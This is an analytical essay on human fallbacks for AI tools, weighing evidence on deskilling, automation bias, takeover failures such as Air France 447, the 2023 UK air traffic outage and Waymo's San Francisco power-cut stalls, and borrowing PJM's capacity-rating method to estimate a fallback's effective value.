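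The share of pilots who fail a test doesn't measure how much skill they have lost, because it depends on the pass mark. Park and colleagues report that 38 percent of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, and treat this as a 38 percent loss of capability. But if the pass mark is 70 and every pilot slips from 75 to 69, all of them fail after losing 8 percent of their score. The pilots may also have failed because they weren't paying attention to what the aircraft was doing, not because they had lost skill. The figure for satellite navigation is based on a correlation between use and spatial memory, which doesn't give the size of a decline.

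The largest test of the model uses scores from PISA, an international student assessment, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. With internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, the model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 mathematics scores. But students can have internet access without delegating their mathematics homework, and curricula, migration and COVID-19 also affected the scores. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't establish a cause.

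The model's good fit is also less impressive than it sounds. Most of the variation in PISA scores is between countries, and the model can't explain it. The model predicts less skill where more people are online, but Finland and Sweden scored far above Indonesia, where fewer people are online. The fit must therefore start from each country's own score. A forecast of no change in any country's score would probably do well by the same measure, since the average fell only from 500 to 472.

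PISA also tests only the equation for H, but the threshold depends on how delegation responds to better AI. In the equations without random variation, full skill remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. The threshold of 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. The outcome depends on these starting values, so a group that starts with more skill might have a higher threshold. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that only long-term studies can test it.

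They claim that the loss is practically irreversible. They estimate that a group with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full skill after giving up AI, and that a society might need centuries. But solving their equation with their own values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92 time units. The longer estimate seems to ignore that recovery speeds up after a slow start. If β is also 0.05 and people delegate everything, their skill falls from full to 1 percent in 92 time units, so in this model recovery can take about as long as the loss did. Recovery may be quicker in practice, because the model lets unused skill fade to nothing, while Bahrick's former students kept much of their Spanish.

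The model is still useful for the shape of the relationship between delegation and skill. It gives a reason to expect that delegating the last few unaided tasks reduces skill far more than delegating the first few. Existing experiments have hardly tested this.

### When people gain other skills

People who stop doing one task usually start doing another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish study, which has the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can spend more time making sure the whole bowel is visible, or deciding which growths matter. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the tool is missing or wrong. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*,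 published in Communications of the ACM, the management researcher Janet Rafner similarly says the goal is for people to "move up the value chain".

This may well be better for patients overall. If the tool works 99 percent of the time, a doctor who is slightly better with it can easily help more people than one who is much better without it. But the new skills help less in an outage, when the department needs the skill that the tool replaced. They help more when the tool degrades silently, because a doctor who is good at judging difficult cases may notice that the drafts have become worse.

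Park and colleagues tested this reply by adding a second skill to their model. When people put all the time they saved into the second skill, their average capability rose slightly above its starting level. The gain disappeared when the AI was good at both skills. This result has the same weaknesses as the rest of the model, but the concern is reasonable for a general-purpose system that can read the scan, draft the report and suggest the treatment.

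A department whose doctors work faster and make fewer errors with the tool will look more skilled every year, even if their unaided reading is getting worse. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. Few of the experiments above followed anyone for more than a few months, so a hospital that kept both figures for several years would also produce some of the best evidence on whether doctors lose skill when they use AI.

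## Taking over: detection, time and numbers

The third premise of the case against human fallback is that taking over is harder in a crisis. It can be true even of people who have lost no skill. A doctor who reads scans as well as ever still has to notice that the AI tool has failed, understand the situation, act before the patient comes to harm, and then do the same for everyone else who is waiting. People handle a demand successfully only if all four steps succeed, so

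P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(in time) × P(capacity)

Each term after the first is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded, so the formula doesn't assume independence. If each of these probabilities were 90 percent, people would handle 66 percent of demands. Improving a strong step does little if another one is very weak. A team with time for only one in ten demands can't handle more than that, however well its members notice and understand them.

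### Following wrong advice

Silent degradation is harder to notice than an outage, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. People may act on a false alarm or fail to act because the computer raised no alarm.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in which people monitored simulated aircraft instruments with an automatic aid. The experimenters told them that the aid was sometimes wrong and the other instruments were always right, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

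Alberdi and colleagues think that complacency, the usual explanation, is often the wrong one. In their study of breast screening, a computer that marked suspicious features led some readers to miss cancers even though readers reported mistrusting it. Readers may search less of the X-ray, treat a missing mark as a sign that a feature is harmless, or want stronger evidence than usual before recalling a patient whose X-ray has no mark. Making the computer more sensitive can backfire, because it then usually marks more harmless features too, and checking those takes time the reader could have spent searching. If these explanations are right, telling staff to be more vigilant will only partly help.

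Another explanation in their review is that people knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save attention for other tasks, especially when they are busy. That would make automation bias worse in a crisis. A doctor with 40 casualties waiting has good reason to sign a plausible draft quickly, and if the tool struggles with unusual cases, this is also when a bad draft is most likely.

The effect can be large. In an earlier experiment by Alberdi and others (2004), readers with the computer found 21 percent of the cancers it had failed to mark, while readers without it found 46 percent of the same cancers. More recent experiments with AI have similar results. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.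 For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) made that comparison by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent without AI, about 3 percentage points higher with a normal AI model, and about 11 points lower with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing them which parts of the image had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the harm. So they were wrong about 27 percent of the time with no advice, as in an outage, and 38 percent of the time with bad advice, as in silent degradation. These were online cases with no patient at risk, and clinicians may be more careful at work.

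Training in AI may not prevent the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 73 percent on diagnostic cases when some of the chatbot's advice contained planted errors, compared with 85 percent when none did.

### Air France 447

People can notice a failure immediately and still not understand it. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected while the plane was cruising over the Atlantic at night. One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit at once announced that he had the controls. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

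The same ice made the aircraft harder to fly by hand. It deprived the pilots of the speed readings they needed, and the inconsistent readings switched the flight controls to a mode in which the pilots had to correct any roll themselves and no longer had the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft was close to the upper limit of its safe range, where the margin before a stall is very small. In terms of the covariance formula, the ice had raised the difficulty for the autopilot and the pilots at the same time.

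The displays showed several messages, but none named the underlying speed problem. One message mentioned a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to worry about flying too fast. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Another alarm had already been sounding for 34 of those seconds, and the pilots may not have registered the new one.

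The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he had not seen what led to the descent. None of the three pilots ever identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, and the co-pilot in the left seat had more than 6,500. But the co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they were expecting them, and nobody had trained them to fly by hand at cruising height. The accident is therefore partly a case of pilots never having learned a skill. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and survived, so this was not the usual result of the fault. Still, the BEA found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in those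 earlier events had thought it irrelevant.

### Surprise in the simulator

A later experiment tested how surprise affected pilots who had just practised what they needed to do. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once when they knew it was coming and once by surprise. Before the surprise stall, the pilots believed they had moved on to an exercise about illusions, and the experimenters had just got them to look away from the instruments.

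The recovery procedure requires pilots to lower the nose before doing anything except switching off the automatics. Sixteen of the 20 pilots gave this priority when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. The researchers scored each pilot on four parts of the procedure, and together the pilots met 46 of 80 criteria when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they didn't. No pilot did better when surprised. Surprised pilots also took about twice as long to respond, 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, partly because they were looking away.

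The pilots did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise condition, so the main problem was probably having to rethink what was going on rather than fear. A real emergency would add fear. But every pilot recovered safely, losing about 12 percent more altitude on average when surprised. Landman and colleagues also say that the practice session was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise.

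How much a slow start matters depends on how much time people have. The pilots of flight 447 had less than a minute before the stall. A doctor who loses an AI tool usually has longer, and could spend ten minutes finding the whiteboard and working out which patients are waiting without most of them coming to harm. A patient with a bleed in the brain may not be able to wait that long, but for many of the others the harder problem is that the doctor has too many patients.

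### The air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control failed. It was ordinary software, not AI. Staff noticed the failure immediately and knew how to do the work by hand, so the case is a good test of how volume alone affects a human fallback. The figures below come from the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator.

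At 8:32 am, the system received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. To identify where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, it selected a point with the code DVL. That code stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and the original plan referred to Devil's Lake. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it, and stopped to avoid passing bad data to the controllers.

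The reserve computer then took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. Both computers had stopped within about 20 seconds. The reserve ran the same software, although it had its own room, power supply and data feed, which would have protected it against a fire or a broken cable. The system had handled more than 15 million flight plans without this combination of circumstances occurring.

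Staff began typing in flight plans that same minute. They had seven terminals, normally used to correct the few plans the software rejected. *Throughput*, the number of demands a system or team can handle in an hour, fell from about 800 plans in a typical busy hour to about 60. At those rates, each hour without the software leaves a backlog that takes more than 12 hours to type in.

The controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which gave everyone some time. But the data go out of date as aircraft change speed or route, so the staff concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air. From 11:00, the European network manager limited flights through UK airspace to 360 an hour. The limit later fell to 60 and then to 30.

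Repairs were slow because the fault was hard to understand. An on-call engineer tried to restart the system remotely and then took an hour and a half to reach the site. The support team did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

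The fallback maintained safety but provided less than a tenth of the software's capacity. The review found no safety incidents resulting from the failure, because staff cut traffic to what they could handle.

NATS, the company that runs the system, estimated that doing 80 percent of the software's work by hand would take about 200 extra staff, providing round-the-clock cover for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if they prevented all of the losses, they would pay for themselves only if a failure this costly happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing to produce more errors. The CAA review accepted that hiring the extra staff would not be justified. The number needed would also be hard to predict, because airlines rewrite their flight plans to avoid delays, which gives the staff more to enter.

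### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. These staff are part of the normal service and don't drive the cars, but the cars depend on them in unusual conditions.

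Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

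Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these, and people had to retrieve it after the others. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the city's transport authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that can't be right if only 829 cars were there. Ordinary traffic also caused some of the stops.

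A fairly small number of stuck cars still did harm. According to SFCTA, one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one waited 53 minutes for an answer. The hotline, the city's fallback for a stuck car, was overloaded at the same time as the cars' remote staff.

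Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That can be plenty when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because the total number of requests then hardly varies from hour to hour. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, called the incident an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which supports his view. The power cut may also have hindered the fallback in other ways. It knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo's own explanation is the backlog. Some stalled cars blocked others, as a commentary from Stanford CIS points out, so answering one car's request might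 not have been enough to free it.

Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. These changes should help in the next power cut, but other events can also affect many cars at once. KQED reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

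### A queue with ten times the usual requests

A simple queue with illustrative figures shows how badly an overloaded team can fall behind. Suppose ten people answer requests that take two minutes each, so the team can handle 300 an hour. Requests normally arrive at random at 240 an hour, which keeps the staff busy 80 percent of the time. The average wait is about 25 seconds, and a manager might reasonably think the team has enough spare capacity.

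Then requests rise tenfold for one hour. The staff answer 300 of the 2,400 requests, leaving 2,100. Someone who joins the back of the queue then will wait seven hours. When requests return to normal, 240 arrive every hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 60 an hour and takes 35 hours to clear.

If staff are normally busy for a share ρ of their time, and requests rise to k times the usual number for T hours, then

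time to clear the backlog = T(kρ − 1) / (1 − ρ)

The formula applies when kρ is more than 1, meaning that the surge exceeds what the staff can handle. The table gives the result for a tenfold surge lasting one hour.

| Staff | Busy in normal times | Unanswered after the surge | Wait at the end of the surge | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2,100 | 7 hours | 35 hours |
| 16 | 50% | 1,920 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
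| 32 | 25% | 1,440 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 80 | 10% | 0 | No backlog | No backlog |

Six extra people hardly reduce the backlog at the end of the surge, but they cut the recovery time from 35 hours to 8. To avoid a backlog altogether, the organisation would need 80 people, who would be idle for nine-tenths of an ordinary day. Few organisations would pay for that, especially if they bought the AI tool to save on staff.

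An emergency department could quite easily face a tenfold surge in work if an outage coincided with a crisis. Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to check a report the tool has drafted and ten minutes to write one from scratch. Losing the tool then multiplies the work per scan by 2.5. If a pile-up also brings four times as many scans, the doctors have ten times as much work as usual.

Sorting the queue by urgency helps far more than working faster. If one request in ten is urgent, the original ten people can answer all 240 urgent requests during the surge, provided someone can pick them out. Hospitals already do this when they decide which patients to see first. But the imaginary department also uses its AI tool to sort scans by urgency, so in an outage the doctors lose both their drafts and the order in which to read the scans.

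### Hospitals without their computers

The best evidence on how patients fare when a fallback takes over comes from hospitals that lost most of their computers. Losing only an AI tool should do less harm, because the staff would still have patient records, laboratory results and a way to view scans.

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on US hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. Counting only these patients avoids a bias, since a hospital under attack may turn away new arrivals and end up with a sicker group. The researchers estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare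 patients.

But hospitals have also coped. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted much of England's health service, but Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no rise in deaths at infected hospitals, where admissions were about 6 percent lower. Death rates are a crude measure, though, and would not show the harm to a patient whose diagnosis came a month late.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025) checked 2,232 US hospitals over the internet and detected disruption at 759 of them. Of the 1,098 services that failed, they identified 239 as directly involved in patient care. Their method could not show what happened to the patients. Some hospital groups postponed all non-urgent work that day, which kept staff free for emergencies.

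CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the affected computers could not restart normally. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. They had a simple fix, but there were far too many machines to repair quickly.

### Work during chatbot outages and bans

Studies of office work are more encouraging. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline in the country for most of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) first found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people who regained access to ChatGPT.

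Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries found different effects. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two analyses of the same ban differ so much that neither is a reliable guide, but the later one suggests that some beginners had been using the tool badly.

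Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found that share trading declined during short ChatGPT outages, but the customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study coped well with outages.

These studies probably make work without AI look easier than it would be now. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old, and everyone in the study had recently done the same work without it. Code and share trades can also usually wait a few days. None of the studies covered people who had to do several times their usual work as soon as the tool stopped.

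### Takeovers that worked

After the attack on Ukraine's electricity network in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power to customers within about six hours. They had a limited number of switches to close, and the equipment still worked by hand. The repair held even though the control computers were still unusable.

The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro lost most of its computers to ransomware in March 2019, and the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. Plants that depended more on computers ran well below capacity. Many others kept running with paper instructions and manual controls, and retired workers who remembered the old methods returned to help. Bainbridge doubted that later generations of workers would have such skills.

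In both cases, and in the air traffic failure, people could reduce or postpone the work to match what they could handle. An emergency department can do this with routine operations but not with casualties from a pile-up, though it can send some of them elsewhere.

### When the neighbours need help too

Hospitals, fire services and electricity companies often plan to help each other in emergencies. This lets each of them keep less in reserve, but it relies on their emergencies happening at different times.

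Suppose ten hospitals each have room for 12 percent more patients than usual (an illustrative figure). If one has to close its doors, the other nine have room for 108 percent of its patients, so everyone gets a bed. If two close, the remaining eight can take only 48 percent of the patients who need a place. If five close, they can take 12 percent. In general, when each hospital has spare capacity s, as a fraction of its usual patients, the group can cope only if the share of hospitals that fail is no more than

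s / (1 + s)

With 12 percent spare capacity, the hospitals can cover the loss of just under 11 percent of their number. A fault in a shared AI tool could disable all ten hospitals at once. A road pile-up or an epidemic would also use up some of the spare capacity before anything failed.

Even a single failure strains neighbouring hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego that lost none of their own computers during a month-long ransomware attack on a nearby hospital group. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 percent compared with the four weeks before, and the typical time in the waiting room rose from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, from 158 to 360.

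Companies that use AI services have a similar arrangement when they plan to switch to another provider if theirs fails. That plan would have been little use during the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026. Mutual aid works better for electricity companies after a storm because, unlike a software fault, a storm damages one region and crews can drive in from others.

Organisations can also draw on a shared reserve without realising how quickly it will run out. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several large London hospitals. The hospitals could no longer match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most people. This was sensible for each patient, but the blood came from a national stock. By late July the stock was so low, partly because of the attack, that the health service asked hospitals across England to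 restrict their use of type O.

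## Estimating what a human fallback is worth

Suppose an emergency department switches off its AI tool one quiet afternoon, and its doctors read 90 percent of the scans correctly without it. The department can't conclude that its human fallback would prevent 90 percent of the harm from the tool's failures, because many of those failures may come on much worse days. A better measure is the fallback's *effective value*, the share of expected loss that it averts, counted over the demands on which it is actually needed:

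effective value = (expected loss without the fallback − expected loss with it) / expected loss without the fallback

A fallback's effective value would be 100 percent if it correctly handled every demand on which the tool failed, and zero if it handled none of them correctly, however well it did in tests.

### When a crisis failure costs 20 times as much

To include harm in the 95/5 example, suppose a failure in ordinary conditions causes one unit of harm and a failure in a crisis causes 20, because the patients are sicker and nobody has time to correct a mistake. All the figures are illustrative.

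| Conditions | Share of scans | Tool fails | Loss per failure | Expected loss without fallback | Doctors fail | Expected loss with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1% | 1 | 0.0095 | 10% | 0.00095 |
| Crisis | 5% | 20% | 20 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| All scans | 100% | 1.95% | | 0.2095 | 12% | 0.101 |

The doctors reduce the expected loss per scan from 0.2095 to 0.101, so their effective value is about 52 percent. This is lower than the 69.5 percent of the tool's failed scans that they read correctly, because effective value weights those scans by harm.

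Crises account for 95.5 percent of the loss that the tool would cause on its own, so the doctors' success rate in crises largely determines the result:

effective value = 4.5% × 0.90 + 95.5% × 0.50 ≈ 52%

If the doctors lose skill and fail on 80 percent of crisis scans instead of 50 percent, the fallback averts only about 23 percent of the loss. A test on a quiet afternoon would still give 90 percent.

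The 80 percent figure is a harsh guess. If the doctors instead lost a fifth of their correct readings in all conditions, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, the effective value would fall to about 41 percent.

### How electricity planners rate a power plant

Electricity planners have a similar problem. They need enough power plants for the few days a year when supply may run short, so they must decide how much of each plant's capacity to count on. PJM, which runs the largest US electricity market, used to multiply a conventional plant's maximum output by one minus its rate of unplanned outages. A 100-megawatt plant with a 5 percent outage rate counted as 95 megawatts, regardless of when the outages happened.

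Another measure, *effective load-carrying capability* (ELCC), credits a plant for what it delivers when supply is short. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024), in which the US energy regulator approved PJM's switch to a new version of this measure for nearly all its plants, describes the calculation. PJM simulates electricity use and plant output for every hour under many weather scenarios. It adjusts consumption until the simulated grid runs short on an average of one day in ten years. It then adds a small amount of one type of plant and measures how much less electricity customers would have to go without:

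rating = reduction in shortage from this type of plant / reduction from the same capacity that never fails

Effective value is the same kind of ratio. It is the loss that real doctors avert divided by the loss that doctors who never failed would avert.

The simulation has to let plants fail together. PJM does this by pairing each simulated cold day with plants' actual performance on a past day of similar temperature, as Graf shows in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*. If many gas plants froze on that past day, they also fail together in the simulation.

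### The winter storms of 2021 and 2022

The older method assumed that each plant fails independently and at the same rate all year. Murphy, Sowell and Apt tested that assumption in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, using 23 years of records from 1,845 generators in PJM's area. In their model, a generator's chance of failing depends on temperature and electricity demand. The model's weekly estimates of lost capacity correlated at 0.47 with the actual figures, compared with 0.15 for the older method.

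Every type of power plant did worse in very hot weather than the standard method assumed, and every type except nuclear also did worse in very cold weather. People use the most electricity at those temperatures. Murphy and colleagues found that using the standard method would have meant buying too little reserve for about ten events and too much most of the rest of the time.

Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, caused 65,622 megawatts of unplanned outages across the south-central United States. More than four million customers lost power and more than 200 people died, according to Mahmud and Dubey (2026), in *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance*. The Texas grid operator had expected 62 gigawatts of capacity from plants that run on fuel such as gas, coal or uranium. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021)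 estimates that 25.4 gigawatts of that capacity failed, including 20.1 gigawatts at gas plants. The cold froze equipment at gas fields as well as power plants, so otherwise sound plants could run out of fuel. The consultancy ScottMadden cites an analysis in which outage rates for gas plants rose from about 10 percent to more than 30 percent as the severe cold persisted.

Winter Storm Elliott took out even more capacity in December 2022, about 90,500 megawatts at once across several regions. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reports a 23 percent failure rate at PJM and quotes a PJM manager saying the outages came "at the worst possible time". The average outage rate in PJM's planning figures was about 5 percent, so the crisis-to-ordinary ratio for its power plants was between 4 and 5.

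Many plants failed in conditions that their owners had said they could handle. NAES's *FERC, NERC Release Final Report on Lessons from Winter Storm Elliott* reports that more than 75 percent of the failures in Elliott happened at temperatures above the plants' own documented lower limits. The investigators blamed 41 percent of failures on mechanical or electrical faults, and Power Magazine notes that these also became more common below freezing.

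Severe cold also makes each failure worse. Mahmud and Dubey studied gas plants in New York from 2013 to 2022. They estimate that in the worst conditions, a plant that had a failure kept only 13 percent of its capacity on average. Half of all complete outages lasted more than 12.7 hours.

### Lower ratings for gas plants

The average rating across PJM's plants fell from about 95 percent under the old method to 79.7 percent under the new one. Horger and Keech (2024) warn in *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results* that this drop exaggerates the correction. PJM had previously allowed for some risks, including winter outages, by buying extra capacity. When it moved those risks into the plants' ratings, it also lowered the total it had to buy. The capacity offered for 2025/26 exceeded the requirement by 2.0 percent under the old method and by only 0.4 percent under the new one.

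Gas turbines now have a much lower rating than most other conventional plants. PJM rated them at 62 percent in its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction*, the first under the new method, and at 67 percent in its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*. The rating is 59 percent in the latest, *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
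|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 79% | 76% |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Coal plant | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Nuclear plant | 95% | 96% | 96% |

A rating can change even if the plants don't. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) attributes the early fall in gas ratings to growing winter risk and, for gas turbines, partly to a change in which plants belong to the class. It also finds that the ratings depend on which past storm days cause most of the simulated shortages. PJM has also changed its method, and Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who work for New England's grid operator, describe similar changes in New England, New York and the Midwest.

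### Are people like power plants?

The comparison works in some respects. A power plant is worth more if it doesn't depend on the thing that causes the shortage. A gas turbine that can switch to fuel stored on site has a rating of 76 percent, 17 points higher than one that can't. To qualify, the turbine must be able to run at full power on the stored fuel for 16 hours a day on two consecutive days. Doctors who can open scans without the hospital network have a similar advantage during a cyberattack.

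The value of a backup depends partly on how long it can last, whether it is a battery or a team of people. PJM rates a four-hour battery at 57 percent and a ten-hour battery at 76 percent, because winter shortages go on for many hours. Similarly, a team of doctors may cope with a one-hour outage but be exhausted by the tenth hour of a longer one.

But doctors may lose skill as their AI tool improves, whereas a gas turbine doesn't become less able to run because the plant next door has become more reliable. A hospital therefore can't measure its doctors' effective value once and keep using the figure. Unlike a power plant, doctors can also do better than their usual capacity suggests, by calling in colleagues or treating the most urgent patients first. But they may not notice when their tool degrades silently, whereas grid operators know when they need a standby plant.

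The biggest practical difference between PJM and a hospital is how much data each has. PJM has decades of outage records from more than a thousand generators, because its plants have to report them. Hospitals have few records of how well doctors read scans without AI in a crisis. A hospital could use PJM's method by recording how well its doctors did in each AI outage and how busy they were, then applying those results to simulated crises of similar intensity. With only two or three bad outages on record, the estimate would depend heavily on what happened in each.

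### Which inputs matter most

The effective value depends on how much of the potential loss comes from crises. Let p be the share of demands that arise in crises, r the tool's crisis-to-ordinary ratio, and c the cost of a crisis failure relative to an ordinary one. Then

crisis share of loss = prc / (prc + 1 − p)

Here p = 0.05, r = 20 and c = 20, which gives 20 / 20.95, or 95.5 percent. Because r and c are multiplied together, doubling how much worse the tool gets in a crisis has the same effect on this share as doubling the cost of a crisis failure.

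The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. Losses are in units of one ordinary failure.

| Input and starting value | Range tried | Effective value | Loss averted per 1,000 scans | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' success in crises, 50% | 7.5% to 73% | 11% to 74% | 24 to 155 | Measured in other settings |
| Tool's crisis-to-ordinary ratio, 20 | 1.04 to 10 | 69% to 53% | 14 to 59 | Measured on other models |
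| Relative cost of a crisis failure, 20 | 1 to 100 | 69% to 50% | 14 to 509 | Guess |
| Share of scans in crises, 5% | 1% to 10% | 58% to 51% | 29 to 208 | Guess |
| Doctors' success in ordinary conditions, 90% | 80% to 99% | 51% to 52% | 108 to 109 | Guess |

The doctors' success in crises has by far the largest effect on the fallback's effective value. Their success in ordinary conditions has almost no effect, although it is the easiest input to measure and the one a test on a quiet afternoon provides.

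The measured ranges are only rough guides. The low figure, 7.5 percent, is how fast UK air traffic staff entered flight plans by hand in 2023, relative to the software. Those staff prevented accidents by cutting traffic, so their throughput may understate how much harm they averted. The high figure, 73 percent, comes from clinicians who diagnosed written cases online without AI or a crisis, so it is probably too high. The tool's ratio ranges from that of the US veterans' risk score to that of the banks' risk models in 2020. The example's starting ratio of 20 is outside this range.

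Changing one input at a time also hides how much the result depends on the ratio and the cost both being high. If the tool gets only 1.2 times worse in crises, as the Southampton hospital model did, and a crisis failure costs only five times as much, the effective value is 80 percent. The same skill loss that cut it from 52 to 23 percent would then cut it only to 73 percent. So skill loss in crises greatly reduces the fallback's value only if crises account for most of the potential loss.

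In Hatmi's simulation of an organisation that relies on AI, varying the rate of deskilling changed worst-case losses by about 3 percent, while varying the correlation of errors across decisions changed them by 13.7 percent. But Hatmi assumed that the AI keeps answering and that employees follow it most of the time, so their own skill seldom affects the outcome. In an outage, employees have no AI advice to follow, so their skill matters more.

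### What the fallback can cost

A fallback costs money even in a year when nobody needs it. The hospital pays for extra staff, training and spare equipment. It should keep the fallback if

annual cost < demands per year × loss averted per demand × cost of one ordinary failure

Suppose the department reads 100,000 scans and spends £1 million on its fallback each year. With the starting values, the fallback averts 10,855 units of loss, so it pays for itself if an ordinary failure costs more than £92 on average. If skill loss brings the doctors' success in crises down to 20 percent, the threshold rises to £206. If the doctors keep their skill but the tool gets only 1.2 times worse in crises, the threshold is £687, because there is less loss to avert.

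The hospital can use this rule to decide whether to keep the whole fallback. To value an improvement to it, the hospital should count only the additional loss averted. Raising the doctors' success in crises by one percentage point averts 200 units a year, whereas one more point in ordinary conditions averts 9.5. Training for crises would therefore be better value than training for ordinary conditions, even if it cost up to 21 times as much per point.

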